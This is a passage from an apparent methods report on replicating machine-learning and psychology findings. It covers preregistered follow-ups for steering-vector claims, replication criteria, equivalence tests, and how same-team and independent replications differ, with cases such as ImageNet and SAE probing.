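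A further experiment showed how sensitive the scores were to the choice of images. The researchers knew each photograph's selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that the label matched the image. They built three test sets from the same candidate pool and checked all the labels by hand.

| How Recht and colleagues chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
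|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure none of the new sets should have been harder.

Engstrom and colleagues attribute this largely to how the images were matched. Recht and colleagues estimated most selection frequencies from about ten annotators per image. ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the unclear photographs, but the new candidate pool still contained many unclear ones. A high estimate was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new image than for an old one.

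Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, though the new images had scored slightly higher in the earlier figures. After correcting for the difference, they attributed 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop to the flawed matching, leaving 3.6 points with a margin of error of 1.5.

The size of the unexplained drop depends on the method. A simple adjustment removes about half of the drop, leaving 5.7 points unexplained. A standard correction for bias leaves 4.6, and a full statistical model of the selection frequencies leaves 3.6. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the true remainder is smaller still, because their model does not account for some annotators accepting images more readily than others.

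Even a careful attempt to rebuild a question set can change the result by far more than the standard error. The margin from random sampling was one point, but the average drop was almost twelve. A fall from 12 points to 3 in a steering study might likewise come from how the team put together the new questions.

Comparisons may hold up better than absolute figures. The classifiers kept almost the same order on the new images, though all scored lower. Similarly, if new questions reduce the gains from two steering vectors, the claim that one works better than the other could still hold, but a claimed gain of exactly 12 points would not. This isn't guaranteed, because a steering vector might improve answers to hard questions and worsen answers to easy ones.

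A team can avoid most of these problems by planning ahead. Recht and colleagues suggest that dataset makers collect more data than they need and keep a random part hidden for several years. The two parts would then differ only by chance, so the hidden part would be ideal for detecting luck and tuning.

### Fifty-four new physics problems

Ran and colleagues' study of physics formulas examines the behaviour of language models, not their internals, but it includes a same-team replication on new questions. The researchers suspected that models apply familiar formulas in conditions where the formulas no longer hold. For example, carbon dioxide's warming influence rises almost in proportion to its concentration for small increases, but not for a doubling.

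Part of the test used "traps", which are textbook problems with one condition changed. The change makes the usual method invalid in some traps and only alters a detail in others, which serve as a comparison because the usual method still works. If models did worse only because the problems were unfamiliar, both kinds of trap should reduce accuracy equally. The effect of interest is the extra drop in accuracy when the usual method becomes invalid.

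The first set contained 38 traps with an invalid method. Ran and colleagues tested 16 configurations of openly available models, giving each problem three times. On average, accuracy fell by an extra 11.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 22.8. The interval is very wide despite about 1,800 answers because the researchers treat each trap, rather than each answer, as one independent unit.

They then ran a preregistered replication with 54 new traps. The extra fall was 12.7 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 21.3, which met the criterion for a successful replication. The estimate had barely changed, but the interval was narrower and now excluded zero. The first result was therefore probably not an accident of the original 38 problems.

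The replication supports a moderate effect across models, which is less than the researchers first looked for. Their original rule required an individual configuration to show an extra fall of at least 15 points, with an interval above zero, and a large effect on another set of problems. Only one of the 16 configurations met the whole rule. The new traps also follow the same design as the old ones, so any flaw in that design could affect both results.

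### Which errors a fresh set exposes

The simplest error is a lucky set of questions. If the vector's true gain is 3 points, a run with 50 questions will still show a gain of 12 or more about 6% of the time. Luck also affects a run with new questions, but it is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. Ran and colleagues found a small-scale version of this in their training study, where models answered by writing short programs. On problems that a model rarely solved, some correct answers were coincidences. When the researchers ran the same programs with new numbers, only about half of the answers were still correct.

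Fresh questions can also reveal that researchers dropped or kept some of the original ones after seeing results. The follow-up corrects for this selection only if the team chooses all the new questions before running the model and then scores every one.

The same goes for tuning to the test set, such as picking the best of 110 settings on the original 50 questions. The new questions weren't used to make that choice, so any part of the 12 points that came from it should disappear.

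A fall from 12 points to 3 could come from any of these errors, or from new questions that are less suited to steering. Recht and colleagues learned more from their drop because they could compare many classifiers. A steering team can make a similar comparison by running the winning setting and ten others, chosen at random from the original search, on both sets of questions. If the winner loses most of its gain and the others do not, tuning is the likely cause. If they all lose about the same, the difference lies in the questions, and the team needs a third set to find out whether the old ones were unusually favourable or the new ones unusually hard.

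## Fixing the rule before the follow-up

Members of the hypothetical team can disagree about a fall from 12 points to 3 because none of them chose a standard before seeing the number. If the team preregisters a rule, it commits to one standard before anyone knows whose view that standard will favour.

### What a usable rule contains

The table shows what the invented team could have written down before running its 200 new questions.

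| What the rule fixes | The invented team's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This vector makes one named model more truthful on short factual questions in English |
| Outcome | Average gain in score, with the vector minus without it |
| Questions and exclusions | New questions from listed sources, with no old facts or templates; refused answers score 0 and stay in |
| Sample size | 200 questions, with none added later |
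| Scorer | One named model version, with its full instructions |
| Test | 95% interval for the average gain, treating each question as independent |
| Smallest effect that matters | 5 points |
| Order of checks | Confirm that the vector was active and the scorer worked, then calculate the gain |
| Verdicts | Success if the interval lies above zero and the gain is at least 5; failure if the whole interval lies below 5; otherwise inconclusive |

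These short entries need exact files behind them. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template for studies of model behaviour, with fields for the exact model version, sampling settings, retry limits and verbatim prompts, as well as the scorer's version and prompt if a model does the scoring. An interpretability team would add the vector, layer and strength. Refused and malformed answers need their own entry, because researchers can drop them, retry them or count them as wrong, and each choice can change the average.

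The team should choose the smallest effect that matters using something other than the data. It might choose 5 points because adding a sentence to the prompt achieves that much without any steering. If the rule set no minimum, a gain of half a point could count as a success in a large enough follow-up.

The team can also work out beforehand whether its sample is large enough to give a clear result. The 200 questions planned in the example are enough to confirm that the vector works, but probably not enough to refute it. If the true gain is 12 points, the follow-up is almost certain to succeed. But if the true gain is zero, it will produce a failure only 42% of the time, and most of the other results will be inconclusive. With 800 questions, the chance of a failure when the true gain is zero would rise to 94%.

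The order of checks matters because a broken run can look like a failed replication. If a bug stops the code from adding the vector, the gain will be close to zero. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, therefore registered two checks in a fixed order. The researchers first checked whether the run had gone as planned, and only then whether it met the criteria for support. Otherwise they could have seen the numbers before deciding whether a technical problem was serious. They also registered the sentences each outcome would allow them to write.

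Such a check can end a test early. *When the harness decides success* (2026) includes a test of whether showing a model its earlier reasoning helps it keep track of facts. The test only makes sense if the model reasons at the steps where the facts appear. The model reasoned enough at those steps in 0 of 20 calls, and in 6 of 20 on a harder version, when the registered minimum was 10. The team therefore stopped the test instead of reporting that the hypothesis had failed.

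Even a carefully worded rule can be read in two ways. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) counted how many claims about compressed models fell below a planning threshold. The plan set a margin of 2 percentage points but added in brackets "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". The researchers read this as permission to use the claim's own margin, which raised the count from 1 of 12 to 5. Another ruling changed it to 4, and that figure was public for ten days before they returned to the uniform margin and got 1 of 11. Applying a rule literally can also give unexpected results. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), the registered verdict changed when the researchers re-rendered the same scenarios. A team can catch some of these problems by testing its rule on a dozen made-up results, especially ones close to a threshold.

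### Cheap runs and unreported trials

A team that studies language models can secretly try out a replication in about an hour, without having to recruit and pay participants as a psychologist would. Kwon's preregistered replication, described below, cost 55 cents in model fees.

Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents are unusually prone to this problem because they are cheap to run and involve many choices. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it, varying the model, the system prompt, the question and several other features. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or an effect in the opposite direction.

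The same thing can happen with a follow-up. Suppose the invented vector does nothing, and the team tries it on 20 different sets of 200 questions. One set may well show a significant gain by luck. If the team then registers that set and runs it again, the follow-up will look like a success even though the vector does nothing. A researcher can select questions this way without meaning to. For example, they might run the new questions once to check the code, notice a poor score, decide that some of the questions are badly worded, and replace them before registering the plan.

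Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, draw the opposite conclusion from low costs and see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They have a point, because a sceptic can write another 200 questions for almost nothing, and testing on those would be better than any registration. But most papers never get such a test. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either, because readers can repeat the version the researchers kept but can't see the ones they abandoned.

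Researchers using Vaccaro's template therefore have to report how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. They also have to confirm that they have not started collecting data. Vaccaro acknowledges that a dishonest team can lie, but for an honest team the form is a reminder to include informal runs, such as a quick test at lunchtime.

### What timestamps and sealed files prove

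Researchers often use a hash, a short code computed from a file, to show that a plan hasn't changed. Almost any change to the file produces a different code. If a team publishes the hash before the run and the file afterwards, readers can check that the two match. For *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the team stored hashes of its settings, prompts and analysis code before each stage of data collection. It also published a list of every test it ran, including the failures. The list addresses a separate problem, since a hash can confirm that one plan stayed the same but can't show how many other plans there were.

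Outsiders have to take a researcher's own record of a date on trust, because anyone can change the clock on their own computer. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) states that its timestamps and hashes are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. Vaccaro recommends an established platform such as OSF Registries.

Dated records also protect against honest mistakes. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a project in which researchers recorded a rule on 16 April 2026 and ran a pilot two days later. The verdict script applied a weaker rule than the registered one and printed "GO". The researchers corrected the error 42 seconds after saving the verdict. The paper makes clear that the correction came after the verdict, so the case for the correction rests on the rule having been recorded two days before the result.

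Keeping the replication questions unseen is harder than fixing the plan in advance. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) froze its plan before making any model calls on those questions. In the first two studies, the researchers saw only counts, not accuracy figures, until every stage had run. They also excluded questions whose reference answers could be recovered, a leak that a hash would not have revealed because the question file had not changed.

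A hash of the questions cannot show that a team has never run them before. The team can partly address this by registering how it will write the questions before it writes them. It then cannot have tested the questions before registration, but it still has some freedom in how it writes them.

### Choices made after registration but before grading

Researchers can make choices between registration and grading. Hollowell's (2026) *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* documents this in unusual detail. Hollowell computed a vector for each of 171 emotions from a model's activations on short stories, then compared how the vectors are arranged in six versions of Gemma 2. The versions came in three sizes, each with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Hollowell had already studied one of the six,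 so this study extended the work to other models rather than replicating it on new questions.

The registration dates from 20 July 2026, before Hollowell had extracted vectors from the five new versions. It fixed the measures, the predicted directions, the kinds of test and, for most comparisons, a "floor", the smallest difference that would count. Some details followed on 25 July, in the grading code. By then Hollowell had measured each model but had not graded any comparison between models.

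Two of the late choices could have affected the results. The registration specified a correction for multiple tests within each group of comparisons but did not list the comparisons in each group. A longer list makes it harder for any one comparison to reach significance. The registration also included a test for a "trend" across the three sizes, which became a comparison of the smallest with the largest. Someone who can see each model's measurements can often tell which option would favour a prediction.

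There is no sign that Hollowell exploited this, and many of the predictions failed. For example, one axis of the arrangement matched human ratings of arousal more closely in larger models, as predicted. The correlation rose by 0.17 in one series of models and 0.22 in the other, above the floor of 0.15. But neither increase was significant after the correction, so Hollowell treats the finding as a lead. The paper calls the choices of 25 July "pre-stated" and keeps the word "registered" for those of 20 July. This seems right, because the choices of 25 July are more trustworthy than choices made after grading but less trustworthy than choices made before any data.

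The floors also affected the results. Instruction tuning reduced the share of variation along the second main axis by an average of 0.32 percentage points. The reduction was statistically significant after correction, but Hollowell graded it as null because it was below the 1-point floor. That floor came from a one-point mismatch between a caption and a figure in an earlier study. It is a sensible guard against reading too much into small differences, but it does not establish how large a difference would be important.

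### Four criteria applied to the invented follow-up

Had the invented team registered nothing, it could have chosen among at least four common criteria.

| Criterion | Result | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Significant gain in the same direction | p = 0.29, so not met | Whether the new questions alone show a gain |
| 95% prediction interval from the original | −0.4 to 24.4, which includes 3 | Whether chance could explain the new result if the true gain is the same in both runs |
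| Direct test of the difference | 9 points, standard error 6.32, p = 0.15 | Whether the two gains differ by more than chance would explain |
| "Small telescopes" | Upper bound of 7.7, below the limit of 8.6 | Whether the true gain is too small for the original run to have had a fair chance of finding it |

The most familiar criterion is a significant effect in the same direction, but whether a follow-up meets it depends heavily on sample size. With 800 questions, the same 3-point gain would have had a p-value of 0.034 and counted as a success. The original run also had a p-value of 0.034, but its gain was four times as large.

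Many Labs 3 was a large project that repeated ten psychological studies, including a classic demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman that people judge things to be more common when examples come easily to mind. The original effect was 0.82 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.17. The new effect was 0.09, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.16, and the project counted this as a success because it was statistically significant. The blog post *An open review of Many Labs 3* objects that the two results are very different, and that a replication should test whether the new effect equals the old one within the margin of error.

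A prediction interval does this by showing where the new result should fall if both runs have the same true gain. Both runs contribute error, so the standard error of the difference is

√(5.66² + 2.83²) = 6.32

and the interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 6.32. The direct test uses the same standard error and divides the difference of 9 points by it. The two criteria are really one calculation, so the team should not count their agreement as two pieces of evidence.

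In this example, the test is very easy to pass because the original run was so imprecise that even a gain of zero would have fallen inside the prediction interval. More new questions would not help much, since even with an unlimited number the interval would run from 0.9 to 23.1, which includes 3. A team can therefore hardly fail this test if its original result was imprecise, but a small and unimportant difference can make it fail if that result was precise.

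Uri Simonsohn proposed the "small telescopes" criterion in 2015, naming it for the idea that an astronomer who reports a planet should have had a telescope strong enough to see it. The team first finds the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, then tests whether the follow-up rules out a gain that large. For 50 questions with a standard deviation of 40 points, that effect is about 8.6 points. With a follow-up gain of 3 points and a standard error of 2.83, the upper bound for a one-sided test at the 5% level is 3 + 1.645 × 2.83, or 7.7 points. This rules out a gain of 8.6 points. The upper end of the usual 95% interval, a stricter bound, is 8.5 points, which is also just below 8.6.

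This is a criticism of the original run as evidence, and the vector may still have an effect. If the true gain is below 8.6 points, 50 questions were too few to detect it reliably, and the team was lucky to get a significant result. The verdict also depends on the 200 questions being independent. If they came from 20 templates, with the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the upper bound would be 10.8 and the follow-up would no longer rule out 8.6.

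The four criteria do not contradict each other. The follow-up does not show a gain on its own, it is compatible with the original estimate because that estimate was imprecise, and it makes the original run look underpowered. The problem arises only if the team picks a criterion after seeing the result and reports it as *the* test of replication. Under the rule in the first table, the result is inconclusive because the interval from −2.5 to 8.5 includes both zero and 5.

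### How to show that an effect is absent

A result of p = 0.29 doesn't show that the vector does nothing, because non-significant results are also common when an effect is real but the study is too small. If the true gain were 5 points, a follow-up with 200 questions would miss significance 58% of the time.

Researchers use an equivalence test to show that any effect is negligible. They choose a margin in advance, here 5 points in either direction, and run two one-sided tests, one to show that the gain is above −5 and the other to show that it is below 5. If both succeed at the 5% level, they can treat the effect as too small to matter. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

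The invented follow-up has a 90% interval from −1.7 to 7.7, so it fails. It was unlikely to pass, because with 200 questions even a vector with no effect would pass only about 10% of the time. The team would need around 550 questions to raise that to 80%. Equivalence tests tend to need large samples because they have to rule out every effect that would matter.

The "small telescopes" criterion resembles the upper half of an equivalence test, except in how the limit is set. Simonsohn's limit of 8.6 points follows from the size of the original study, while the 5-point margin is a judgement about what is useful. Here the follow-up rules out an effect of 8.6 points but not one of 5, so the vector may still be useful.

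### A replication that met its rule

Two same-team replications from 2026 show how such rules work in practice. Both are about what models do, and neither looks at their internals.

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) studied AI systems that shorten their notes to save memory. A rumour can end up stored as fact because the word "reportedly" is easy to cut. Kwon wrote each statement in two forms, one with its source and certainty in labelled fields and one with the same information in brackets. Claude Haiku 4.5 shortened both, and a reader model that could not see the original notes judged whether the shortened versions still expressed the doubt.

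With the first ten statements, the labelled form did only 3.7 points better, and the interval included zero. After learning of this null result, Kwon wrote 50 more statements on a wider range of subjects, and the advantage across all 60 rose to 15.8 points. The choice of statements could have produced the effect, even unintentionally.

Kwon therefore wrote another 60 statements to the same specification and published them with a rule before running them. The rule had two parts:

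- If a sign test gave p of 0.05 or more, the effect had not replicated and the paper's main claim would become "not shown". A sign test counts how many statements favour each form and ignores by how much.
- If the average advantage fell outside a band from 8 to 25 points, the size prediction had failed, whatever the sign test showed.

Kwon also ruled out adding runs or conditions later. The new advantage was 15.6 points, with an interval from 11.4 to 20.0. The labelled form did better on 38 statements, worse on one, and tied on the rest. The result met both parts of the rule and would also pass all four criteria above.

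The size band made this a tougher test than the sign test alone, which a small but consistent advantage could have passed. The band's lower limit was about half the original effect, so the effect could shrink considerably and still pass. The rule's weakness was that it had no inconclusive verdict. A few scattered results with p = 0.06 would have counted as a failure to replicate, even though they would have been poor evidence against the effect. The result was strong enough that this flaw did not affect the verdict.

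Kwon is more careful elsewhere in the paper about concluding that there is no difference. On Haiku, a version in full sentences did better than the labelled form by 3.3 points, which was not a detectable difference. But the 90% interval, from −9.2 to 1.9, extended beyond a 5-point margin, so Kwon does not claim that the two forms are equally good.

### A replication that got a lenient label

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave language models a simulated laboratory with a limit of 60 measurements. Each measurement of a candidate was noisy, so the model had to choose between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. At the end, the model named one candidate and was scored on that candidate's true value, with a maximum of 8.762.

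Only one of the original study's six preregistered prompt comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average score rose by 0.0699 (interval 0.027 to 0.113) when the prompt told DeepSeek V3.1 how to select its final candidate.

Karim and Keon repeated this comparison with 120 new seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random noise and failed measurements in a simulation, so it corresponds to a question elsewhere in this report. The landscape of candidates stayed the same, so the replication could show whether the first result came from a lucky draw of noise, but not whether it would hold on another landscape.

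The rule allowed three readings of the result. A positive average improvement would count as a replication if its interval was above zero, and as "direction holds, not significant" if the interval included zero. An average of zero or less would not count as a replication. After excluding one run with an unreadable answer, the researchers had 119 pairs. The average improvement was 0.008, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.052, so the official reading was "direction holds, not significant".

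The label "direction holds" is too lenient. If the prompt had no effect, the average would still be positive about half the time, and nearly half of all replications would get this label. The interval is more informative because its upper end is below both the original estimate of 0.0699 and 0.06, the smallest effect that the study was designed to detect. Under a rule that set the smallest effect at 0.06, as the invented team's rule set it at 5 points, this result would have counted as a failure. Karim and Keon kept the registered label but, to their credit, wrote plainly that the original result "did not hold up".

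The other criteria reverse the pattern in the invented example. Based on the published intervals, the difference between the two results is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05. The original study was larger here and had a 33% chance of detecting an effect of only about 0.033, which the new data do not rule out. "Small telescopes" therefore gives no reason to call the original study too small, but the direct test suggests that its estimate was too high.

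In an unplanned comparison, the average score with the selection rule in the prompt was 7.736 in both studies. Without the rule, it was 7.664 in the original and 7.728 in the replication. The original study probably found a difference because its runs without the rule happened to score low, not because the rule helped much.

Karim and Keon also had trouble showing that an effect was absent. In a separate check on the wording of their prompts, they had registered a margin of ±0.06 within which the final scores would count as unchanged. With 60 pairs of runs, four of the comparisons could not have met that margin even if the wording had made no difference. They could have discovered this before registering the margin by using the variation from their earlier runs in the same kind of calculation as the invented team's.

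## What changes when the same team does the replication

A preregistered rule keeps a team from changing the standard after it sees the result. But the same team will probably reuse most of its code, scorer and habits in the follow-up, and the rule doesn't change those. Outsiders would repeat fewer of the original flaws, but they would also be more likely to get the experiment wrong. So a team's successful replication of its own claim usually deserves less weight than an outsider's, while its failure to replicate the claim may deserve more.

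### What the team carries over

Suppose the invented steering team's script uses a slightly longer system prompt whenever the vector is on, and this prompt causes part of the 12-point gain. Replacing the questions would not remove this flaw. It also would not correct a scorer that prefers long answers, which would be a problem if the vector makes answers longer.

People also have habits when they write questions. Anything unusual in how Kwon phrases a rumour, for example, probably ended up in both sets of 60 statements.

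Other choices, such as how to format the prompt or which answers count as refusals, go unreported because they seem too obvious to mention. If the effect depends on one of them, the team may never find out, since it will make the same choice again without thinking.

Finally, the team has a stake in the answer, since it may have built a year of work on the vector. Even an honest team can treat good and bad results differently, for instance by searching for bugs after a gain of 3 points but not after a gain of 12. Registering the order of checks in advance limits this.

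An independent team has less of a stake in the original claim, but it can still have the other problems. If it reuses the original code and the judge's instructions, it inherits their flaws. The original team can write a new scorer, as Shalev Merin did, or pay somebody else to write the questions, so author overlap is only a rough guide to how much the two runs share.

The original team also knows from practice that doubling the vector's strength breaks the model's grammar, and it knows whether its code counts layers from zero or one. An outsider who gets the layer wrong will probably find no gain.

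### Why a success loses more weight than a failure

To see how much a shared error matters, suppose for illustration that a true effect passes the follow-up 90% of the time and a false one passes 5% of the time. A success is then 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A failure is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

Now suppose that 20% of the false effects rest on a shared error, which makes them pass 90% of the time, just like true ones. The chance that a false effect passes becomes

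0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22

A success now favours the claim by only 0.90/0.22, or about 4 to 1. A failure still counts against it by 0.78/0.10, or 7.8 to 1. If the team had given the claim a 50% probability beforehand, a success would raise that to 80% instead of 95%, and a failure would lower it to 11% instead of 10%.

When a team replicates its own result, the effect may be real, or both studies may share an error. A shared error does not explain a failure to replicate, where the effect has not appeared even with the original code, scorer and style of question. This does not assume that anyone is dishonest.

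The 20% is a guess, and the strength of a success depends heavily on it.

| Share of false effects that rest on a shared error | A success favours the claim by | A failure counts against it by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 5% | 9.7 to 1 | 9.1 to 1 |
| 20% | 4.1 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |

The share has to be counted among false effects that passed the original run. It is probably higher there than among all the ideas the team tried, because ideas that benefit from a flaw are more likely to pass that run.

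A larger follow-up does not solve the problem. Suppose 20% of false effects have a shared error. Even if every true effect passed and no false effect passed by luck, that 20% would still pass, and a success would favour the claim by only 5 to 1. Repeating the follow-up doesn't help much either. Two successes in a row would favour the claim by 324 to 1 without shared errors, but by just 4.9 to 1 with them. The second success adds little because most of the false effects that pass the first follow-up have a shared error.

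An outside team has the opposite weakness. Suppose it shares no errors with the original team but botches 20% of its runs, and a botched run always fails. A success still favours the claim by 18 to 1. But the outside team fails to replicate a true effect 28% of the time, so a failure counts against the claim by only 3.4 to 1, less than half as much as a failure by the original team.

### When a team's own failure is weak evidence

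The calculation assumes that the team is at least as careful as before and does not want the replication to fail. A team may come to prefer a negative result, perhaps because it now promotes a rival method or because a surprising reversal would attract more readers than a second success. If this preference turned a third of all successes into failures, replications of a true effect would fail 40% of the time, and a failure would count against the claim by only 2.1 to 1. A success would still favour the claim by about 4 to 1.

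The usual preference, for success, has the reverse effect. If the team turned a quarter of its failures into successes by finding an excuse to rerun them, a success would favour the claim by only 2.2 to 1, but a failure would still count against it by 7.8 to 1. In both cases, the preference weakens only the evidence from results the team wanted. Readers therefore need to know what result the team wanted when it ran the follow-up, because its preference may have changed since it published the original.

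The "same team" may also have lost its practical knowledge, for example if the student who wrote the code has left and a new student rebuilds it from the paper. If the new student botches one run in five, a failed replication counts against the claim by 2.9 to 1, even though the two papers share most of their authors. The team can guard against this by first rerunning the original questions with the new code to check that the old gain returns.

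### Do teams succeed more often with their own findings?

In *Replications in Psychology Research* (2012), Makel, Plucker and Hegarty searched the full publication history of 100 leading psychology journals for the word "replication" and read 500 randomly chosen articles from the results. Only 68% of these were actual replications, which implies that replications make up about 1.07% of all psychology articles. Most of the replications succeeded, but they were significantly less likely to succeed if they shared no author with the original.

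The search probably missed most replications, and those it found may be unusual. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* reports that database searches of this kind overlook more than 80% of the articles whose authors identify a replication. Same-team replications are common in some fields. Inside Higher Ed reports that when Makel and Plucker searched the top 100 education journals, the original team had carried out 48.2% of the replications they found.

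A difference in success rates between same-team and outside replications does not show what caused it. Better technique and errors carried over from the original study both raise a team's success rate with its own findings. Teams may also choose to repeat their most reliable findings, while outsiders choose the ones they doubt.

The largest gap comes from research on social priming, the idea that a subtle cue can change how people behave. In one famous study, people primed with the word "professor" did better on a trivia quiz than people primed with "soccer hooligans". Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of 49 such findings.

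| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| No original authors | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

Mac Giolla and colleagues are unconvinced by the possible defense that the outsiders lacked skill or that priming effects depend on conditions nobody has identified. More than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and all 52 replications would have had to go wrong. A rough calculation supports their view. If all the effects were real and a competent run detected them 90% of the time, outsiders who botched nine runs in ten would still have less than a 1% chance of failing 52 times in a row.

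This is strong evidence that the outsiders did not fail merely through clumsiness, but it does not show exactly what the original authors did differently. Only one of the 12 successes was preregistered, and successful replications tended to have smaller samples than unsuccessful ones. A team that registers its rule and uses many questions may therefore do better than these figures suggest. Social priming is also an unusually weak field. By comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims and obtained a significant result in the original pattern for 55% of them.

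The gap is smaller in visualization research, which studies how people read charts. In *Replication Studies*, Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026) compared 86 replication studies from 51 papers with the originals.

| Replication team | Studies | Consistent with the original | Partly consistent | Not consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares an author with the original | 26 | 15 (57.7%) | 10 (38.5%) | 1 (3.8%) |
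| Independent | 60 | 26 (43.3%) | 20 (33.3%) | 14 (23.3%) |

Teams contradicted their own earlier work in only one of 26 replications. Liang and colleagues warn against concluding that author overlap caused the difference, because replications with overlapping authors also differ in topic, design, publication and reporting. They count a wide range of studies as replications. Ten of the 86 replaced the human participants with a computer model, and only two of those ten fully agreed with the original. A model's readings of a chart may differ from a person's, regardless of who runs the study.

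### Does a team's own success predict an outsider's?

A more direct test is whether findings that a team has already repeated hold up better than others when outsiders try them. Protzko and Schooler (2020) describe a reanalysis by Kunert (2016) as the only evidence, and indirect evidence, on whether researchers' expertise affects replication. Kunert used data from the Reproducibility Project, in which independent teams repeated 100 psychology studies. For 44 of the effects, the original paper had already included more than one demonstration.

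If effects are real but depend on unknown conditions, those 44 should have replicated more often than the others. Instead, outsiders replicated 29% of them and 41% of the others. Kunert calculated that the data were 8.7 times as likely if internal replication made no difference as if it helped. The effects also shrank by the same amount in both groups. Kunert concluded that the original researchers had probably obtained many of their repeated successes through practices such as stopping data collection at a convenient moment or leaving out failed studies.

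This implies less for a steering team because the internal replications were unlike a single preregistered follow-up with a promise to publish. They were mostly conceptual, meaning they tested the same theory with a different design, and they came from papers that could omit failures. Also, 69% of the internally replicated effects came from social psychology, where effects are harder to replicate, though Kunert found no benefit from internal replication within social psychology alone. The data for cognitive psychology were inconclusive.

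### The retracted four-lab project

Protzko and colleagues (2023) used a design that could have distinguished between the two kinds of team much better. Four laboratories each put forward four new findings from their pilot studies and retested them with about 1,500 people or more. All four laboratories then replicated all 16 findings, which gave 16 replications by the discovering laboratory and 48 by the other three.

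The published paper reported that 55 of the 64 replications succeeded. On average, the effects were about as large in the other laboratories as in the one that discovered them, although individual findings varied more between laboratories than chance would explain. If these results held up, they would suggest that author overlap matters little when studies are large and preregistered. But the laboratories were partners in one project, so they were less independent than outsiders would be.

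*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. Jessica, a computer scientist who was a reviewer in the journal's investigation, quotes the reasons in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test. They had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the main claim, although they claimed in the paper that they had. They had also chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported both incompletely.

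The critique *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024), by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, led to the investigation. It showed that the project was originally meant to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The project found no support for this idea, and the team moved most of those results to a supplement and wrote about replicability instead.

Jessica also points out that the paper uses "original discovery" inconsistently, sometimes for an effect from a pilot study and sometimes for one from a later confirmatory test. The success rate means something different in each case, because the laboratories chose which pilot findings to put forward.

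The stated reasons do not include false data, and the comparison between laboratories may still be roughly right, but it cannot count as a planned test of author overlap. The project also shows how limited a registration can be, because the team registered plans for its individual studies but not for the analysis behind the claim in the title. The team included leading advocates of preregistration, who almost certainly knew of the risk.

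### How one interpretability team reversed its own conclusion

Interpretability has no comparable survey of author overlap, but in one well-documented case a team overturned its own result. The case concerns probes built on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features. A sparse probe reads a small number of these features instead of the raw activations that an ordinary probe reads.

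In 2024, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels published a post titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, based on a two-week research sprint. They expected sparse probes to help when training data are scarce or badly labelled, because a probe that can only use meaningful features is less likely to fit noise. They tested this on more than 60 classification datasets, using one layer of the model Gemma 2 9B.

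The sparse probes beat the best of five standard methods 27% of the time, and 35% of the time when there were fewer than 34 training examples. They did better still against logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, when the labels were corrupted. Kantamneni and Engels also liked a case study on a grammar dataset, where a single feature seemed to spot sentences that people had labelled wrongly. They concluded that sparse probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit".

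They used the test data to pick the autoencoder that won most often, which helped the sparse probes, and to pick the best standard method, which helped the competing methods.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the full paper, reached the opposite conclusion the following year. It reported that simple methods achieved similar results even on the tasks where sparse autoencoders had first looked promising. Kantamneni and Engels explained what they had done differently in a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025).

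| | 2024 post | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | More than 60 | 113 |
| Models | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B, with the core results repeated on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Comparison | Sparse probe against a standard method | Best available method with and without sparse probes in the pool, chosen on validation data |
| Grammar case study | One feature finds mislabelled sentences | Logistic regression finds the same problems |
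| Conclusion | A useful addition | No consistent advantage |

The new comparison matches the practical question more closely, because a researcher who adds sparse probes to a set of tools does not know beforehand which will do best on new data. In the revision, the team therefore used validation data to choose a method, first without sparse probes among the options and then with them, and measured how much the test score changed.

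The team changed the datasets, the models, the comparison and some of the standard methods, so the overall reversal has no single cause. Both studies also include the grammar dataset and another that separates human-written from AI-written text, so the larger collection was not a fresh question set.

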